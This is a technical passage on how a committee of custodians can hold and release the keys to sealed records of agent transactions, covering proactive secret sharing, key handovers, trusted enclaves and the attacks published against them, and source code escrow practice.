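Thefts build up in the same way. An intruder who breaks into a different custodian each year has four key shares after four years, even if every custodian repairs its security afterwards. In *Proactive Secret Sharing*, Herzberg, Jarecki and colleagues (1995) therefore divide the key's life into periods and have the custodians replace all their shares at the start of each one. In their example of a secret that has to last five years, weekly replacement gives an intruder one week, instead of five years, to break into enough custodians.

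In the earlier two-of-three example, the private key was 5, and custodians 1, 2 and 3 held 9, 2 and 6, which are points on the line 5 + 4z modulo 11. They replace their shares as follows:

1. Each custodian picks a random line whose value at z = 0 is zero. Suppose they pick 3z, 7z and 4z.
2. They exchange values of these lines as they did when they generated the key. Custodian 1 now has 3, 7 and 4.
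3. Each adds these values to its old share. Custodian 1 gets 9 + 3 + 7 + 4 = 23, which is 1 modulo 11. The others get 8 and 4.
4. Each deletes its old share and everything it received in step 2.

The new shares lie on the line 5 + 7z. Its value at zero is still 5, so the public key hasn't changed and the custodians can still open old records. An intruder who copied custodian 1's share last week and custodian 3's share this week holds the shares 9 and 4. With the usual weights these give 7·9 + 5·4 = 83, which is 6 modulo 11, not the correct key, 5.

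A dishonest custodian could use this procedure to destroy the archive. If custodian 1 picked the line 1 + 3z instead of 3z, the shared private key would become 6, and no quorum could open the old records. Each custodian therefore also publishes 2 raised to its slope, modulo 23. Custodian 1 publishes 2³ = 8. Custodian 2, which received 6, checks that 2⁶ equals 8² modulo 23, and both are 18. The dishonest line would have given it 7, and the check would have failed because 2⁷ is 13 modulo 23.

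If custodian 2 complains, custodian 1 can answer by revealing the value it sent and the randomness it used to encrypt that value. Everyone else can then repeat the encryption and see who lied. If custodian 1 can't defend itself, they leave out its line.

The custodians also have to replace the keys that protect their messages, because an intruder who stole custodian 1's message keys could impersonate it for as long as those keys remained valid. Each custodian signs its new message key with the old one. An intruder who still has the old key can sign and publish a different new key, but the other custodians then see two new keys for the same custodian and know that someone broke in.

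Herzberg and colleagues assume that fewer than half the custodians are corrupt in any period, and count a custodian that is corrupt during a replacement as corrupt in both the period before and the period after. A 4-of-7 committee is meant to withstand three corrupt custodians, the most this assumption allows.

### Rebuilding one lost share

Suppose custodian 3 now loses its new share, 4. If custodians 1 and 2 sent it their own shares, it could compute the private key. In the method of Herzberg and colleagues, custodians 1 and 2 therefore disguise their shares first. Each picks a random line that equals zero at z = 3, say 2(z − 3) and 5(z − 3). They exchange values as before and add them to their shares, which turns 1 and 8 into 9 and 1.

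Custodian 3 receives the 9 and the 1 and finds the line through them modulo 11, which is 6 + 3z. At z = 3 the line gives 15, or 4 modulo 11, which is the share the custodian lost. At z = 0 it gives 6, from which the custodian learns nothing about the private key.

Custodians may not know that their shares are damaged, so at the start of each period every custodian publishes its list of everyone's public values, which are 2 raised to each key share. The custodians accept the majority's list and repair the share of any custodian whose own value differs from it. In a 4-of-7 committee, this works as long as four good shares are left.

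### Handing the key to a new committee

Custodians also resign, get bought by the seller's parent company, or fail a later independence check. The new committee may need a different size or threshold. *CHURP* (Maram, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) credits an early method for such a change to Desmedt and Jajodia.

Suppose the two-of-three committee hands over to five new custodians, any three of whom should be able to open records. Old custodians 1 and 3 hold 1 and 4. They multiply these by their usual weights, 7 and 5, and get 7 and 9, which add up to the private key, 5, modulo 11. Neither reveals its number. Each hides it in a random parabola, because it takes three points to determine a parabola:

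- custodian 1 picks 7 + 2z + z²
- custodian 3 picks 9 + 3z + 4z²

Each sends every new custodian the value of its parabola at that custodian's number. The new custodians each add the two values they receive, which gives them 4, 2, 10, 6 and 1. These shares lie on 5 + 5z + 5z². Any three of the new custodians can open records sealed to the original public key, and nobody has computed the private key, 5.

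Desmedt and Jajodia's method has no check against cheating, so a real handover needs published values like those in the replacement procedure. The handover must also protect against an intruder in both committees. If the old and new custodians hold points on the same polynomial during the transfer, an intruder who controls three members of each 4-of-7 committee may have six shares, when four are enough to recover the secret.

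CHURP raises the threshold during the handover. Hacking Distributed's *Decentralize Your Secrets with CHURP* (2019) gives the example of five custodians, any three of whom can normally use the key. During the handover, using the key requires all five, so an intruder with three shares learns nothing.

CHURP hides the private key in a two-variable polynomial, B(x, y), as its value at (0, 0). For a 4-of-7 committee, the polynomial has degree three in *x* and degree six in *y*. Between handovers, each custodian *i* holds the column B(i, y), and four columns determine the key. During a handover, each new custodian *j* receives the row B(x, j), and determining the key takes seven rows. The new custodians add a random polynomial that is zero at (0, 0), then exchange values to turn their rows back into columns.

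With 100 custodians, a handover took 2.92 seconds on a local network and 4.54 seconds over intercontinental links. The custodians exchanged about 2.3 MB, compared with 5.3 GB for the best earlier practical scheme. By Maram and colleagues' formula, seven custodians would exchange about 13 KB. These figures come from a system built for blockchains and assume that everyone follows the protocol. If someone cheats or stops responding, the custodians must switch to a slower version that sends messages through the blockchain. For seven companies keeping agent records, getting everyone to take part on the same day would be harder than the computing, which is trivial.

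The blockchain platform Oasis chose CHURP for its key manager. A handover starts once enough time has passed and enough machines have applied to join. The design postpones the feature that identifies who supplied a corrupted share, because it takes a lot of computation. A committee with financial penalties would need that feature from the start.

CHURP, like the 1995 scheme, assumes that fewer than half of each committee is corrupt. With a 5-of-7 rule, the custodians would want protection against four corrupt members, a majority. *Communication-Efficient Proactive Secret Sharing for Dynamic Groups with Dishonest Majorities* (Eldefrawy, Lepoint and Leroux, 2019) presents protocols for members to join and leave when a majority is corrupt.

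All these methods use one joint key, so a handover takes the same work for ten records as for ten million. Under the simple method suggested earlier for agents that often meet new counterparties, the sealer encrypts seven separate shares for each record, so the custodians have to reshare every record separately. The old encrypted shares also remain in the public log, so the custodians must delete the private keys that open them. These are good reasons to prefer a standing committee with a joint key for records that have to last many years.

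### What resharing cannot repair

Resharing no longer protects the key once an intruder has four shares from the same period. Boneh, Partap and Rotem note in *Proactive Refresh for Accountable Threshold Signatures* that whoever gets a quorum's keys in one period can keep signing forever, because the public key never changes. A stolen decryption key also opens the existing archive, and creating a new key pair protects only new records.

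Firms that hold cryptocurrency for others already create new keys instead of resharing when they use signatures that identify the signers. Boneh and colleagues explain that such schemes previously couldn't refresh their shares, and that the cost of registering a new public key limits how often these firms change keys. For an archive of sealed records, someone would also have to re-encrypt the old records to the new key, and the old ciphertexts would still be in the log.

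Resharing also can't prove that anyone deleted an old share. After a complete change of committee, seven former custodians may each still have a copy, and any four of those copies open the archive. Replacing at most three custodians at a time is therefore safer. The three who leave can't open the archive with their last shares unless they get a fourth from someone who stayed and should have deleted it.

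If only three of seven shares survive, the custodians can't rebuild the others, so they have to make any repairs while at least four still have good shares.

### Backups and drills

The simplest protection is for each custodian to keep a second copy of its share. If each copy has an independent 10% chance of loss, the custodian has a 1% chance of losing both, and the chance that a 4-of-7 committee can't open a record falls from 0.27% to about one in three million. But a second copy can also be stolen, as Benaloh and colleagues point out about Estonia's internet elections, where a single key decrypts all the ballots. They add that backups are less sensitive when a thief needs several keys. If the extra copies raised each custodian's chance of corruption from 5% to 7%, the chance of a corrupt quorum would rise from 0.02% to 0.07%, which is worth accepting for the lower risk of loss. The two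 copies must not depend on the same building, employee or password.

However, a custodian that restores a backup made before a resharing gets a share that no longer fits the others, like the 9 that produced the wrong key above. Four forgotten backup tapes from the same period are also still enough to open the archive. Each resharing therefore has to end with every custodian making a new backup, testing it, and destroying the old one.

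A drill would have exposed IACR's problem before anyone voted. For sealed agent records, an auditor could publish a test record every three months and ask each custodian for a decryption share. The proof that a decryption share is correct also shows that the custodian still has its key share, so the auditor can identify any custodian that fails. Some drills should require custodians to restore their key shares from backup, and some should happen when the employee who usually handles requests is away.

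With the same 2% annual loss as before, a committee that never checks and rebuilds its shares has an 8% chance of losing the key over fifteen years. Doing so once a year reduces that chance to about 0.008%.

But drills can also teach custodians to approve whatever appears on their screens. Benaloh and colleagues report that election trustees often press the buttons they are told to, on devices and software that someone else gave them. A drill for agent records should include some requests that don't meet the release condition, and a custodian that approves one should fail the drill.

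### A share that unlocks with time

The custodians can also prepare a fallback in case too many of them are gone. A time-lock puzzle, which Rivest, Shamir and Wagner proposed in 1996, hides a value behind a long calculation that more computers can't speed up. In a small example, *N* = 7 · 11 = 77 and the solver has to square the number 2 ten times modulo 77. Someone who doesn't know the factors has to go through 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16 in order, because each step needs the one before. Ten squarings raise 2 to the power 1,024, and the puzzle's maker, who knows the factors, can reduce that exponent modulo 6 · 10 = 60 to 4 and calculate 2⁴ = 16 directly. In practice, *N* has hundreds of digits and the solver has to do trillions of squarings.

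The delay a time-lock puzzle provides is hard to predict. In 1999, Rivest published a puzzle meant to take 35 years, and the programmer Bernard Fabrot solved it in 2019 after about three and a half years of computing. Someone also has to run the calculation, and whoever made the puzzle knows the answer from the start. A public randomness service such as drand avoids the long calculation. The sealer can encrypt a value so that it can be unlocked with a signature the service will publish on a set date. But drand depends on a committee that must neither leak its key nor disappear.

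A time lock also opens whether or not the release condition, a dispute, has been met. If it held the whole private key, anyone could read all 1,024 records once the time was up, so it should hold only one extra share. Suppose the custodians create an eighth share and lock it for ten years. Until then, opening a record takes four of the seven custodians. Afterwards, any three can open it with the public share, so the committee moves from the 4-of-7 row of the table to the 3-of-7 row. The chance of a failed opening falls from 0.27% to 0.02%, and the chance of a corrupt quorum rises from 0.02% to 0.4%. This suits records that become less sensitive with age, such as pump prices, but is a poor choice for medical files.

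After each resharing, the locked share no longer works with the other custodians' new shares, so the custodians have to lock a new one in a new puzzle. The old puzzles stay public, and when one opens, the share inside it and three undeleted shares from the same period are enough to recover the key.

### Paying for years of waiting

IACR's trustees were members of its election committee and had to look after their keys for a few weeks. Custodians of agent records may have to pay for servers, backups and drills for six years without a dispute ever arising. If each of seven custodians charges $600 a year, the committee would cost $4,200 a year. That is far too much for one buyer and one seller of pumps, but only $4.20 per pair if a thousand pairs share the committee.

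Deposits are harder to share. The $144,000 archive in the earlier example required a $36,000 deposit from each of the four colluders. Nobody knows in advance which four custodians would collude, so all seven have to pay the deposit. At 5% interest, locking up these deposits costs $12,600 a year, three times as much as the work itself. A committee that serves a thousand pairs also guards a thousand archives, so a leaked key is worth more and the deposits have to be larger.

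Paying into a common fund in advance, as suggested earlier, also helps if the buyer or seller is bankrupt by the time a dispute arises. But a custodian paid six years of fees on the first day has little reason to look after its share in the fifth year. The fund could instead pay each custodian after every drill it passes and hold back the last payment until the custodian's successor passes one. Paying custodians for each opening would give them a reason to approve doubtful requests, so any fee for handling a request should be the same whether they approve or refuse it.

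The fund also needs a reserve for at least one handover, because a custodian that goes bankrupt can't pay for its own replacement. When the money runs out or the agreed period ends, the remaining custodians should delete their shares on a date that everyone knows in advance, so that the shares don't stay on servers that nobody is paid to protect.

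## Keeping the key in trusted hardware

A custodian that keeps its key share in an ordinary file can copy it, sell it, or hold on to it after promising to delete it. An enclave can prevent this. The custodian still runs the machine, but only one fixed program can read the share, and that program uses it only when a request meets the release condition. Some designs put the whole key in a single enclave, which makes the committee unnecessary as long as nobody breaks the enclave.

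### How a program comes to hold a key

Amazon's cloud has a well-documented version of this. Its Nitro Enclaves are isolated virtual machines with no disk of their own, and its Key Management Service (KMS) stores customers' keys and uses them only as a written key policy allows. Suppose custodian 1 wants such an enclave to hold its share of the key to the pump records. With the features described in AWS's *Cryptographic attestation* and AWS's *Condition keys for Nitro Enclaves*, it could proceed as follows:

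1. Custodian 1 builds the release program into an image file. The build tool prints a SHA-384 hash of the whole image, known as PCR0, and separate hashes of the operating system kernel and the application. These hashes are the program's measurements.
2. The custodian creates a wrapping key in KMS, with a policy that lets only an enclave with that PCR0 use it.
3. The program starts in the enclave and generates a key pair. Amazon's hypervisor, the software that keeps virtual machines apart, signs an attestation document containing the measurements and the new public key.
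4. The program sends this document to KMS and requests a symmetric key. KMS checks the signature and PCR0 and encrypts its reply to the program's public key, so the server that relays the reply can't read it. KMS also returns a copy of the symmetric key encrypted under the wrapping key.
5. The program takes part in the custodians' key generation, so its share never exists in readable form outside the enclave. It encrypts the share with the symmetric key and gives the server both ciphertexts to store.
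6. After a restart, the program obtains a new attestation document and sends it to KMS with the wrapped copy. If PCR0 still matches, the program gets the symmetric key back and can decrypt its share.

Engineers call this sealed storage, a term unrelated to sealed records. In Intel's SGX, the processor derives the encryption key from a secret in the chip and the identity of the program, so the enclave doesn't need an outside service. If the chip fails, the share is lost.

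An enclave can also receive a finished key. Microsoft's *Secure Key Release feature with AKV and Azure Confidential Computing (ACC)* describes a vault that exports a key to any enclave whose attestation satisfies the key's policy. The vault then has the key too, much like the dealer in the earlier two-of-three example.

For the pump records, the complete policy has two parts:

```
Amazon's KMS allows Decrypt and GenerateDataKey only if
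    kms:RecipientAttestation:ImageSha384 = "5d0e...a913"

The release program returns true only if
    the arbitrator's signature on the order verifies
    the order names this entry and fits its label
    the order is at most 14 days old
    this month's count for buyer and seller is below 10
```

KMS checks which program is making the request, but nothing about the dispute. Azure has the same limit, since the rules in Microsoft's *Azure Key Vault secure key release policy grammar* cover only claims about the computing environment. The release program therefore has to handle everything to do with pumps. When the policy returns true for entry 702, the program adds one to the count, saves it, and only then computes a decryption share. If it saved the count after computing the share, the custodian could cut the power between the two steps and get an uncounted share.

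Amazon's activity log records the measurements with each KMS request. An auditor can use the log to see when the program loaded its share, but not which records the program opened.

### What the buyer and seller still have to trust

A measurement identifies a program but doesn't show that the program is correct. If a programmer wrote "above 10" instead of "below 10", the faulty program would still have a valid PCR0. The buyer and seller therefore need the source code and a reproducible build, which produces the same bytes, and so the same PCR0, for everyone who compiles it. The image also contains much more than the release program. Trail of Bits' *A few notes on AWS Nitro Enclaves* (2024) advises developers to check the kernel, its configuration, and several ready-made components included by the build tools.

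Anyone who can update the program or the key policy can get around both. AWS offers a measurement of the certificate that signed the image and recommends it for flexibility. This measurement stays the same when the code changes, so if the policy is based on it, anyone with the signing key could install a release program that always returns true. If custodian 1 creates its KMS key without writing a policy, AWS supplies a default that gives the custodian's account full access, including decryption. Custodian 1 could then decrypt its stored share without an enclave. *AWS KMS Policy for TEE Auto-Unseal*, part of the documentation for the key-protection project Containment Chamber, warns users about this mistake.

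Microsoft's *az keyvault key* lists an option that makes a release policy immutable. This would prevent dishonest updates, but it would also prevent bug fixes. For the pump records, it would be better to write the update rule into the program itself. The old version could pass its share to a new one only after the buyer and the seller had both signed the new PCR0 and 30 days' public notice had been given. The key policy would have to allow only that change.

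Attestation also depends on the vendor's signing keys. Someone who has them can sign a statement that the approved program is running in an enclave when it isn't. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay on enclaves (more generally called trusted execution environments, or TEEs) by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, argues that Intel and AMD almost certainly keep the root secrets of the chips they ship, though it admits that this is speculative. If they do, a government could demand those secrets from the chip maker and access to the machine's traffic from the cloud provider, and would then have everything it needed for such an attack. The US government issued more than 11,000 national security letters in 2023, and these letters forbid the recipient to tell the customer.

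Even genuine attestation shows which software is running, but not on which machine. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that a team led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden tested seven ways of tying an attestation to an encrypted connection, and that none prevented someone from diverting the connection to a compromised machine. The flaw affects Meta's private AI processing for WhatsApp, among other systems. An old custodian handing over its share of the pump key could check a genuine enclave and then encrypt the share to a different machine.

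The program needs a clock to enforce the policy's 14-day limit, and many enclaves take the time from the machine they run on. Custodian 1 could set that clock back to make a three-month-old order look new. The program can instead get a signed time from an outside server, but it has to send a fresh random number with its request and accept only a signed reply that includes the number. Otherwise, the custodian could save a signed time and deliver it later.

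The enclave program also needs current evidence of outside facts, such as whether the arbitrator's order still stands. If the arbitrator withdraws the order after two days, custodian 1 can keep the withdrawal from reaching its enclave. The program should require a fresh signed statement that the order still stands, and refuse to help open the record if none arrives. A custodian that controls the network connection can then stop its own enclave from helping, but can't force it to help. A 4-of-7 committee can still open the record without three of its members.

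### Rollback

If a thief stole the arbitrator's signing key, they could sign orders for all 1,024 entries, but the limit would keep the program from opening more than ten a month.

If one enclave holds the whole key and the thief is working with the company that runs the machine, the company can reset the enclave's count of openings. Encryption prevents the company from reading or altering the count, but not from restoring an earlier one. Before the first opening, the company copies the enclave's encrypted state from the disk. After ten openings, it stops the enclave, puts the old copy back and restarts the enclave. KMS decrypts the old state just as it would the latest one, because both are genuine, and the count is zero again. After 102 such restarts, the thief has the whole archive.

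To prevent this, the program has to compare its stored state with something the company can't rewind. It could publish a hash of each new state in the transparency log and, after every restart, require a fresh checkpoint signed by the log's witnesses. Dividing the key among seven enclaves also helps, because each keeps its own count. Restoring one enclave's old state yields extra decryption shares only from that enclave, and the thief would need three more companies to do the same.

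Server memory has a similar weakness while a program is running. Current Intel and AMD server chips encrypt the data they write to memory, but can't check whether the data they read back is the latest version. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) compares this memory to a locked notebook without page numbers or dates.

### The breaks of 2022 to 2026

Secret Network is a blockchain for private transactions. In 2022 it kept the same master key, the consensus seed, in the SGX enclave of every machine that validated transactions. On 9 August of that year, researchers disclosed a flaw in some Intel processors that could expose an enclave's secrets. Another group bought an inexpensive PC with an affected chip, registered it as an ordinary member of the network, and extracted the seed. Their account, *How Stuff Gets eXposed*, explains that the seed could decrypt every private transaction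 since the current chain began. They signed a message with a key derived from the seed to prove they had it, then destroyed their copy.

Attestation should have kept that PC out, because the flaw was already public. But when Intel releases a fix, its attestation service may keep accepting unpatched machines for months to give manufacturers time to distribute the fix. In this case, Intel planned to start rejecting them in March 2023, then moved the date up to 29 November 2022. Secret Network's developers stopped all new registrations on 4 October, eight weeks after the disclosure.

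Secret Network (2022) said that fewer than 5% of its machines had the flaw, that it could trace nearly all of those to known participants, and that it was confident no data had leaked. The researchers replied that nobody can know this, because an attacker could have copied the seed without leaving a record on the blockchain. The researchers have the better argument, because using a copied decryption key in private also leaves nothing for the network to find.

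The later breaks affected the main enclave products for servers:

| Disclosed | Attack | Products | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Battering RAM | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 memory | brief physical access |
| September 2025 | WireTap | Intel SGX with DDR4 memory | physical access |
| October 2025 | TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP with DDR5 memory | physical access and control of the operating system |
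| May 2026 | extraction of attestation seed | AMD EPYC Milan | software only |
| September 2026 | DDRop | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP with DDR5 memory | brief physical access and control of the host |
| November 2026 | Mior | AMD SEV-SNP | control of the hypervisor and firmware, and a device such as a graphics card |
| November 2026 | Skyfall | AMD SEV-SNP | control of the hypervisor |

TDX and SEV-SNP protect an entire virtual machine, while SGX protects part of one program. The 2025 attacks all used a small device placed between a memory module and its slot. The Battering RAM device cost under 50 euros, according to KU Leuven, and equipment for the other two attacks cost about $1,000. *TEE Anchor* (2026) traces Battering RAM and TEE.fail to memory encryption that always turns the same data at the same address into the same ciphertext, which only new hardware can change.

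The WireTap attack extracted a machine's attestation key in less than 45 minutes. The researchers used a forged attestation to join Secret Network's test network and received its consensus seed, three years after the first exposure. SecurityWeek reports that they also obtained the keys to contract data on Phala, another private blockchain. Phala then announced that it would leave SGX for Intel's TDX and Nvidia's equivalent, according to the security auditor Hacken. Four weeks after WireTap, another attack, TEE.fail, defeated the latest protections from Intel, AMD and Nvidia, according to *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025). The TEE.fail researchers also produced a TDX attestation that passed at Intel's highest trust level despite containing nonsensical measurements.

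The Hacker News (2025) reported that Intel, AMD and Arm responded to Battering RAM by saying that physical attacks are outside what their products are meant to withstand. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) maintained that position for its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) likewise announced that there would be no fix. After TEE.fail, Secret Network told its users that neither data nor funds were at risk.

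Researchers have also broken AMD's protections without opening the server. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software attack that extracts the root seed of the attestation keys on EPYC Milan processors. AMD derives the keys for every firmware version from this seed, so a machine whose seed has leaked can pass for a fully updated one.

The Mior attack made a malicious virtual machine report the measurement of a harmless one. According to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026), it also gave access to a protected machine's memory in all 1,000 attempts on the one processor tested. The Skyfall attack recovered a disk-encryption key from a test machine that the researchers had modified to make this easier. AMD treated both as flaws to fix. It lists chip-level updates dated 12 August and planned to give server makers the remaining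 firmware in November for Skyfall and December for Mior.

Intel is retiring SGX. Antipov (2026) reports in *Конец эпохи SGX* that Xeon Diamond Rapids will be the last generation to include it, and that security updates will continue until the early 2030s. Custodians who start with SGX now may have to move their shares before the records stop being sensitive. SGX's replacement, TDX, puts a whole operating system inside the protected area, so outsiders have far more code to check.

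### One extracted key opens every past record

As with any other theft of the key, patching the chip and changing the key protects only later records. That may be enough for a company that uses enclaves for live work, such as running a model on a customer's data, but not for an archive in a public log. Secret Network responded to the 2022 exposure by building a way to replace its seed, and acknowledged that this would limit a future compromise to historical data, which is all that a log of sealed records contains.

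The attacker can also break the enclave long after it last used the key. Anyone who had registered an affected machine with Secret Network before the freeze kept a sealed copy of the seed on the machine's disk and could extract it years later. A custodian of agent records could do the same by unplugging an old server, leaving it unpatched, and waiting for researchers to publish the next flaw.

Storage that depends on an outside service is safer here. A share encrypted with a wrapping key in Amazon's KMS can't be read without that key, so deleting the key after each resharing makes the old copies unreadable. This partly solves the problem that nobody can prove a custodian deleted its old share, but everyone then has to trust that Amazon deleted the key and that the program didn't leak the share earlier.

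An enclave also has to protect the key for as long as the archive matters. If the chance that someone extracts the key is 5% a year, which is only a guess, a single enclave has a 26% chance of losing it within six years. Adding enclaves with copies of the same key increases the risk. If each of seven has a 5% chance of leaking during the key's life, the chance that at least one does is 30%. If each holds only a share of a 4-of-7 key, the risk falls to the 0.02% given earlier. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* makes the point that having more operators makes it easier to detect a wrong result but harder to keep a secret, unless they split the secret. The essay warns that splitting slows a busy network, but the delay hardly matters for three records in a dispute.

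### The case for trusting a guarded data centre

Many engineers accept the vendors' view that physical attacks are tolerable. The Ritual engineer, who thinks current attestation has serious gaps, still considers a data centre's physical security the most practical protection. Google's data centres have armed guards, biometric locks and six layers of access control. An attacker would have to bring in the equipment, install it in a live server and retrieve the data, and several people would probably know. *TEE Anchor* also concludes that machines in such data centres resist these attacks better. The essay quotes Dionna Glaze, a former Google engineer, who argues that the technology exists to make compelled disclosure too expensive, and that a provider would be foolish to steal from customers when one whistleblower could destroy its business.

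De Meulemeester and colleagues object that vendors sell these products as protection from the cloud provider itself. The parts for their device cost $159, and a technician or contractor can install it in one short visit. Someone could also plant it before the server is delivered, or the police could demand access.

Relying on a guarded data centre is reasonable for records of pump prices. A cloud provider would not risk its business for the $144,000 archive in the earlier example, though an underpaid contractor might risk their job for it. The argument is weaker for records that a government wants, because the provider's lawyers would give the government access.

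It also works only if the enclave really is in a guarded data centre. According to the Ritual engineer, attestations from Google's confidential virtual machines carried no Google signature confirming this, so anyone could run the same published firmware at home and get an identical-looking attestation. Azure and Amazon do sign such a statement, but Amazon's enclaves have no memory encryption, so they don't protect against an Amazon employee with physical access. Intel has published a standard that lets any hosting company vouch for its own machines, but the tools for it had not yet shipped when the essay appeared. A custodian with a server in its own office has the physical access to attack it and possibly the motive, so the committee should accept only enclaves whose location someone else has signed for. Guards can't stop Mior or Skyfall, because an administrator could carry out either attack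 from inside the provider's own systems.

### Hardware, custodians or both

The two methods fail in different ways, which is a good reason to combine them. The last column is for the case where no vendor's enclaves hold more than three of the seven shares.

| Failure | Whole key in one enclave | 4-of-7 without enclaves | 4-of-7, each share in its own enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| a flaw exposes one vendor's enclaves | archive exposed | no effect | up to three shares exposed |
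| one operator turns dishonest | safe unless it can break the enclave | one share exposed | safe, with at most one share exposed |
| four custodians collude | does not apply | archive exposed | exposed only if they break four enclaves |
| the release program has a bug | wrong records may open | staff may catch it | wrong records may open if four run the same program |
| one machine fails for good | key lost without a backup | six shares left | six shares left |

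A committee could put three shares in Intel enclaves, two in AMD enclaves and two in Amazon's. A flaw that works remotely against one vendor would then expose too few shares to open any record. TEE.fail and DDRop affected both Intel and AMD, which together would hold five shares, but an attacker would still have to reach at least four machines in person. Using different vendors therefore protects mainly against software flaws and stolen attestation keys, while keeping the machines in different buildings protects against physical attacks. The committee must meet both requirements as well as the earlier limit of two custodians per controller. Amazon's two enclaves reach that limit, so none of the Intel or AMD machines can be in its data centres.

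Containment Chamber already splits a master key with Shamir's method and protects the pieces with several KMS keys, each of which requires attestation. Amazon hosts all the KMS keys, so splitting the master key doesn't protect against a failure at Amazon.

If each custodian has a 5% chance of turning corrupt, and one corrupt custodian in five can break its own enclave, the enclaves reduce the chance of a corrupt quorum from one in 5,200 to about one in three million. If a method of breaking the enclaves becomes public and every custodian can use it, the chance returns to one in 5,200. The hardware therefore shouldn't make secrecy worse than with custodians alone, as long as people still choose the custodians carefully. It would also supply the context-bound modules that Lin and colleagues consider necessary.

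Enclaves make shares easier to lose. A failed chip or a faulty software update can leave a share unreadable, and a custodian can't keep a paper backup because it must never see the share. A committee that uses enclaves therefore needs its drills and resharing even more.

The release program should also require a signature from the custodian's own staff for each order. Otherwise, if all seven enclaves run the same program, one bug could open the archive without anyone at the seven companies having read the request.

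## What software source code escrow shows about conditional release

When the buyer asks to open entry 702, the custodian must decide what to do if the seller objects. Software source code escrow companies have dealt with such objections since the 1980s, and their contracts and court cases show how conditional release works when businesses depend on it.

Software vendors usually supply a program as object code, which computers can run, and keep the source code, which programmers need to repair or change the program. If a vendor closes, its customers can keep using the program but can't fix it. In a three-party escrow agreement, the vendor deposits the source code with an agent, who gives it to the customer if the vendor fails, stops supporting the program or breaches the contract. According to Raymond, in *Software Licenses, Source Code Escrows, and Trustee Powers*, vendors are reluctant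 to agree because customers can use the threat of a release as leverage in arguments over support. Small vendors often have to accept anyway to win a large customer.

### A release step by step

SourceFile's *SourceFlex Software Escrow Agreement* (2000) is a typical contract of this kind. A release goes as follows:

1. The customer notifies SourceFile, the agent, that a release condition has occurred. The customer must have paid its fees and must not be in default under its licence.
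2. SourceFile sends the vendor a copy of the notice.
3. The vendor has 30 days to send "contrary instructions", a written statement that the condition hasn't occurred or that the vendor has cured the problem.
4. If the vendor doesn't answer, SourceFile gives the customer a copy of the code.
5. If the vendor objects, SourceFile keeps the code until both sides jointly tell it what to do, or until five business days after it receives a court order or an arbitrator's final decision. It can also ask a court to make the two sides litigate the matter between themselves.
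6. A customer who receives the code may use it only to maintain and support the software. It must keep the code confidential and destroy it when the licence ends.

The vendor doesn't have to give any evidence in step 3, so one sentence from its lawyer is enough to turn a 30-day wait into a lawsuit or an arbitration. The escrow agent Iron Mountain uses a similar clause that requires only company letterhead and an authorised signature, as shown in Law Insider's *Common use of Contrary Instructions Clause in Contracts*. Under the Danish Escrow Institute's stricter standard agreement, the supplier has to substantiate its objection in writing within ten calendar days, or the customer gets the code.

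Vague release conditions make it easier to object to a release. One of SourceFile's conditions is any event that shows "with reasonable certainty" that the vendor is unable or unwilling to meet its obligations. Reasonable people can disagree for months about whether an event meets that standard, and the escrow agent does not want to decide. Seven custodians applying such a phrase to the pump records might split three to four, and the outcome would depend on who was on the committee.

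For agent records, the Danish rule is the better model. The side that objects should have to give its reasons by a deadline, and the arbitrator who is already hearing the dispute can rule on them. An objection should also stop any scheduled deletion. Otherwise, if the custodians destroy each month's key shares after six months, as suggested earlier, a seller could prevent an opening by delaying it for that long.

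The agreement also lets SourceFile do nothing while a fee is unpaid. If the debt remains 30 days after a warning, SourceFile can end the agreement and return the code to the vendor. A vendor that has agreed to pay the fees may stop paying just as it begins to fail, and the customer then has to notice and pay instead. The prepaid common fund suggested earlier would prevent this problem for custodians and buyers.

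### When nobody answers the notice

Few disputes over source code escrow reach a court, as the law firm Fieldfisher notes in *Source code escrow*. One exception is *Jadian, Inc. v. National Quality Assurance USA, Inc.*, in the US District Court for the Western District of Michigan. National Quality Assurance (NQA), a certification company, depended on an unstable program from a vendor with six staff. In 2008, NQA and the vendor signed an escrow agreement with Iron Mountain, for which NQA paid $200 a quarter. Iron Mountain had five business days to pass a request for the code on to the vendor, which then had ten business days to object.

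In May 2014 the vendor sold its business to a new company, Jadian, which didn't hire the two developers who kept the program running. Within a week, NQA found that about 1,000 of its invoices had not gone out. NQA stopped paying in July, Jadian stopped providing support, and a month later NQA asked Iron Mountain for the code. According to the Sixth Circuit's appeal judgment in *Epazz, Inc. v. National Quality Assurance USA, Inc.* (2021), Jadian had never told Iron Mountain about the takeover or given it a new address. Nobody answered the notice of NQA's request, so Iron Mountain released the code.

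Jadian sued almost three years later and lost. The trial judge found that Jadian had broken the contract first and awarded NQA $58,350 for three projects that NQA had paid for but never received. NQA had not misappropriated a trade secret, because the escrow agreement authorised both the release and the later use of the code. Crowell & Moring's *Untangling a Messy Dispute* (2021) advises vendors to bind their customers by contract to keep released code confidential.

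Treating silence as consent makes some sense for software, since a vendor that ignores its mail has probably stopped supporting its customers too. But the pump seller's silence is weak evidence of whether the buyer has a real claim, and a warehouse worker named in the records might never hear of the request. Custodians should therefore send notices to several addresses, test those addresses in their drills, and require the arbitrator's signature even if nobody objects.

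### Two contracts with different triggers

Piksel built the platform for FilmFlex, a British video-on-demand company. Their service contract listed several events that would release the source code, including FilmFlex appointing another developer. The separate escrow agreement followed the standard form of the escrow agent, NCC. It covered mainly insolvency and failure to maintain the software, but also the vendor's death, although Piksel was a company.

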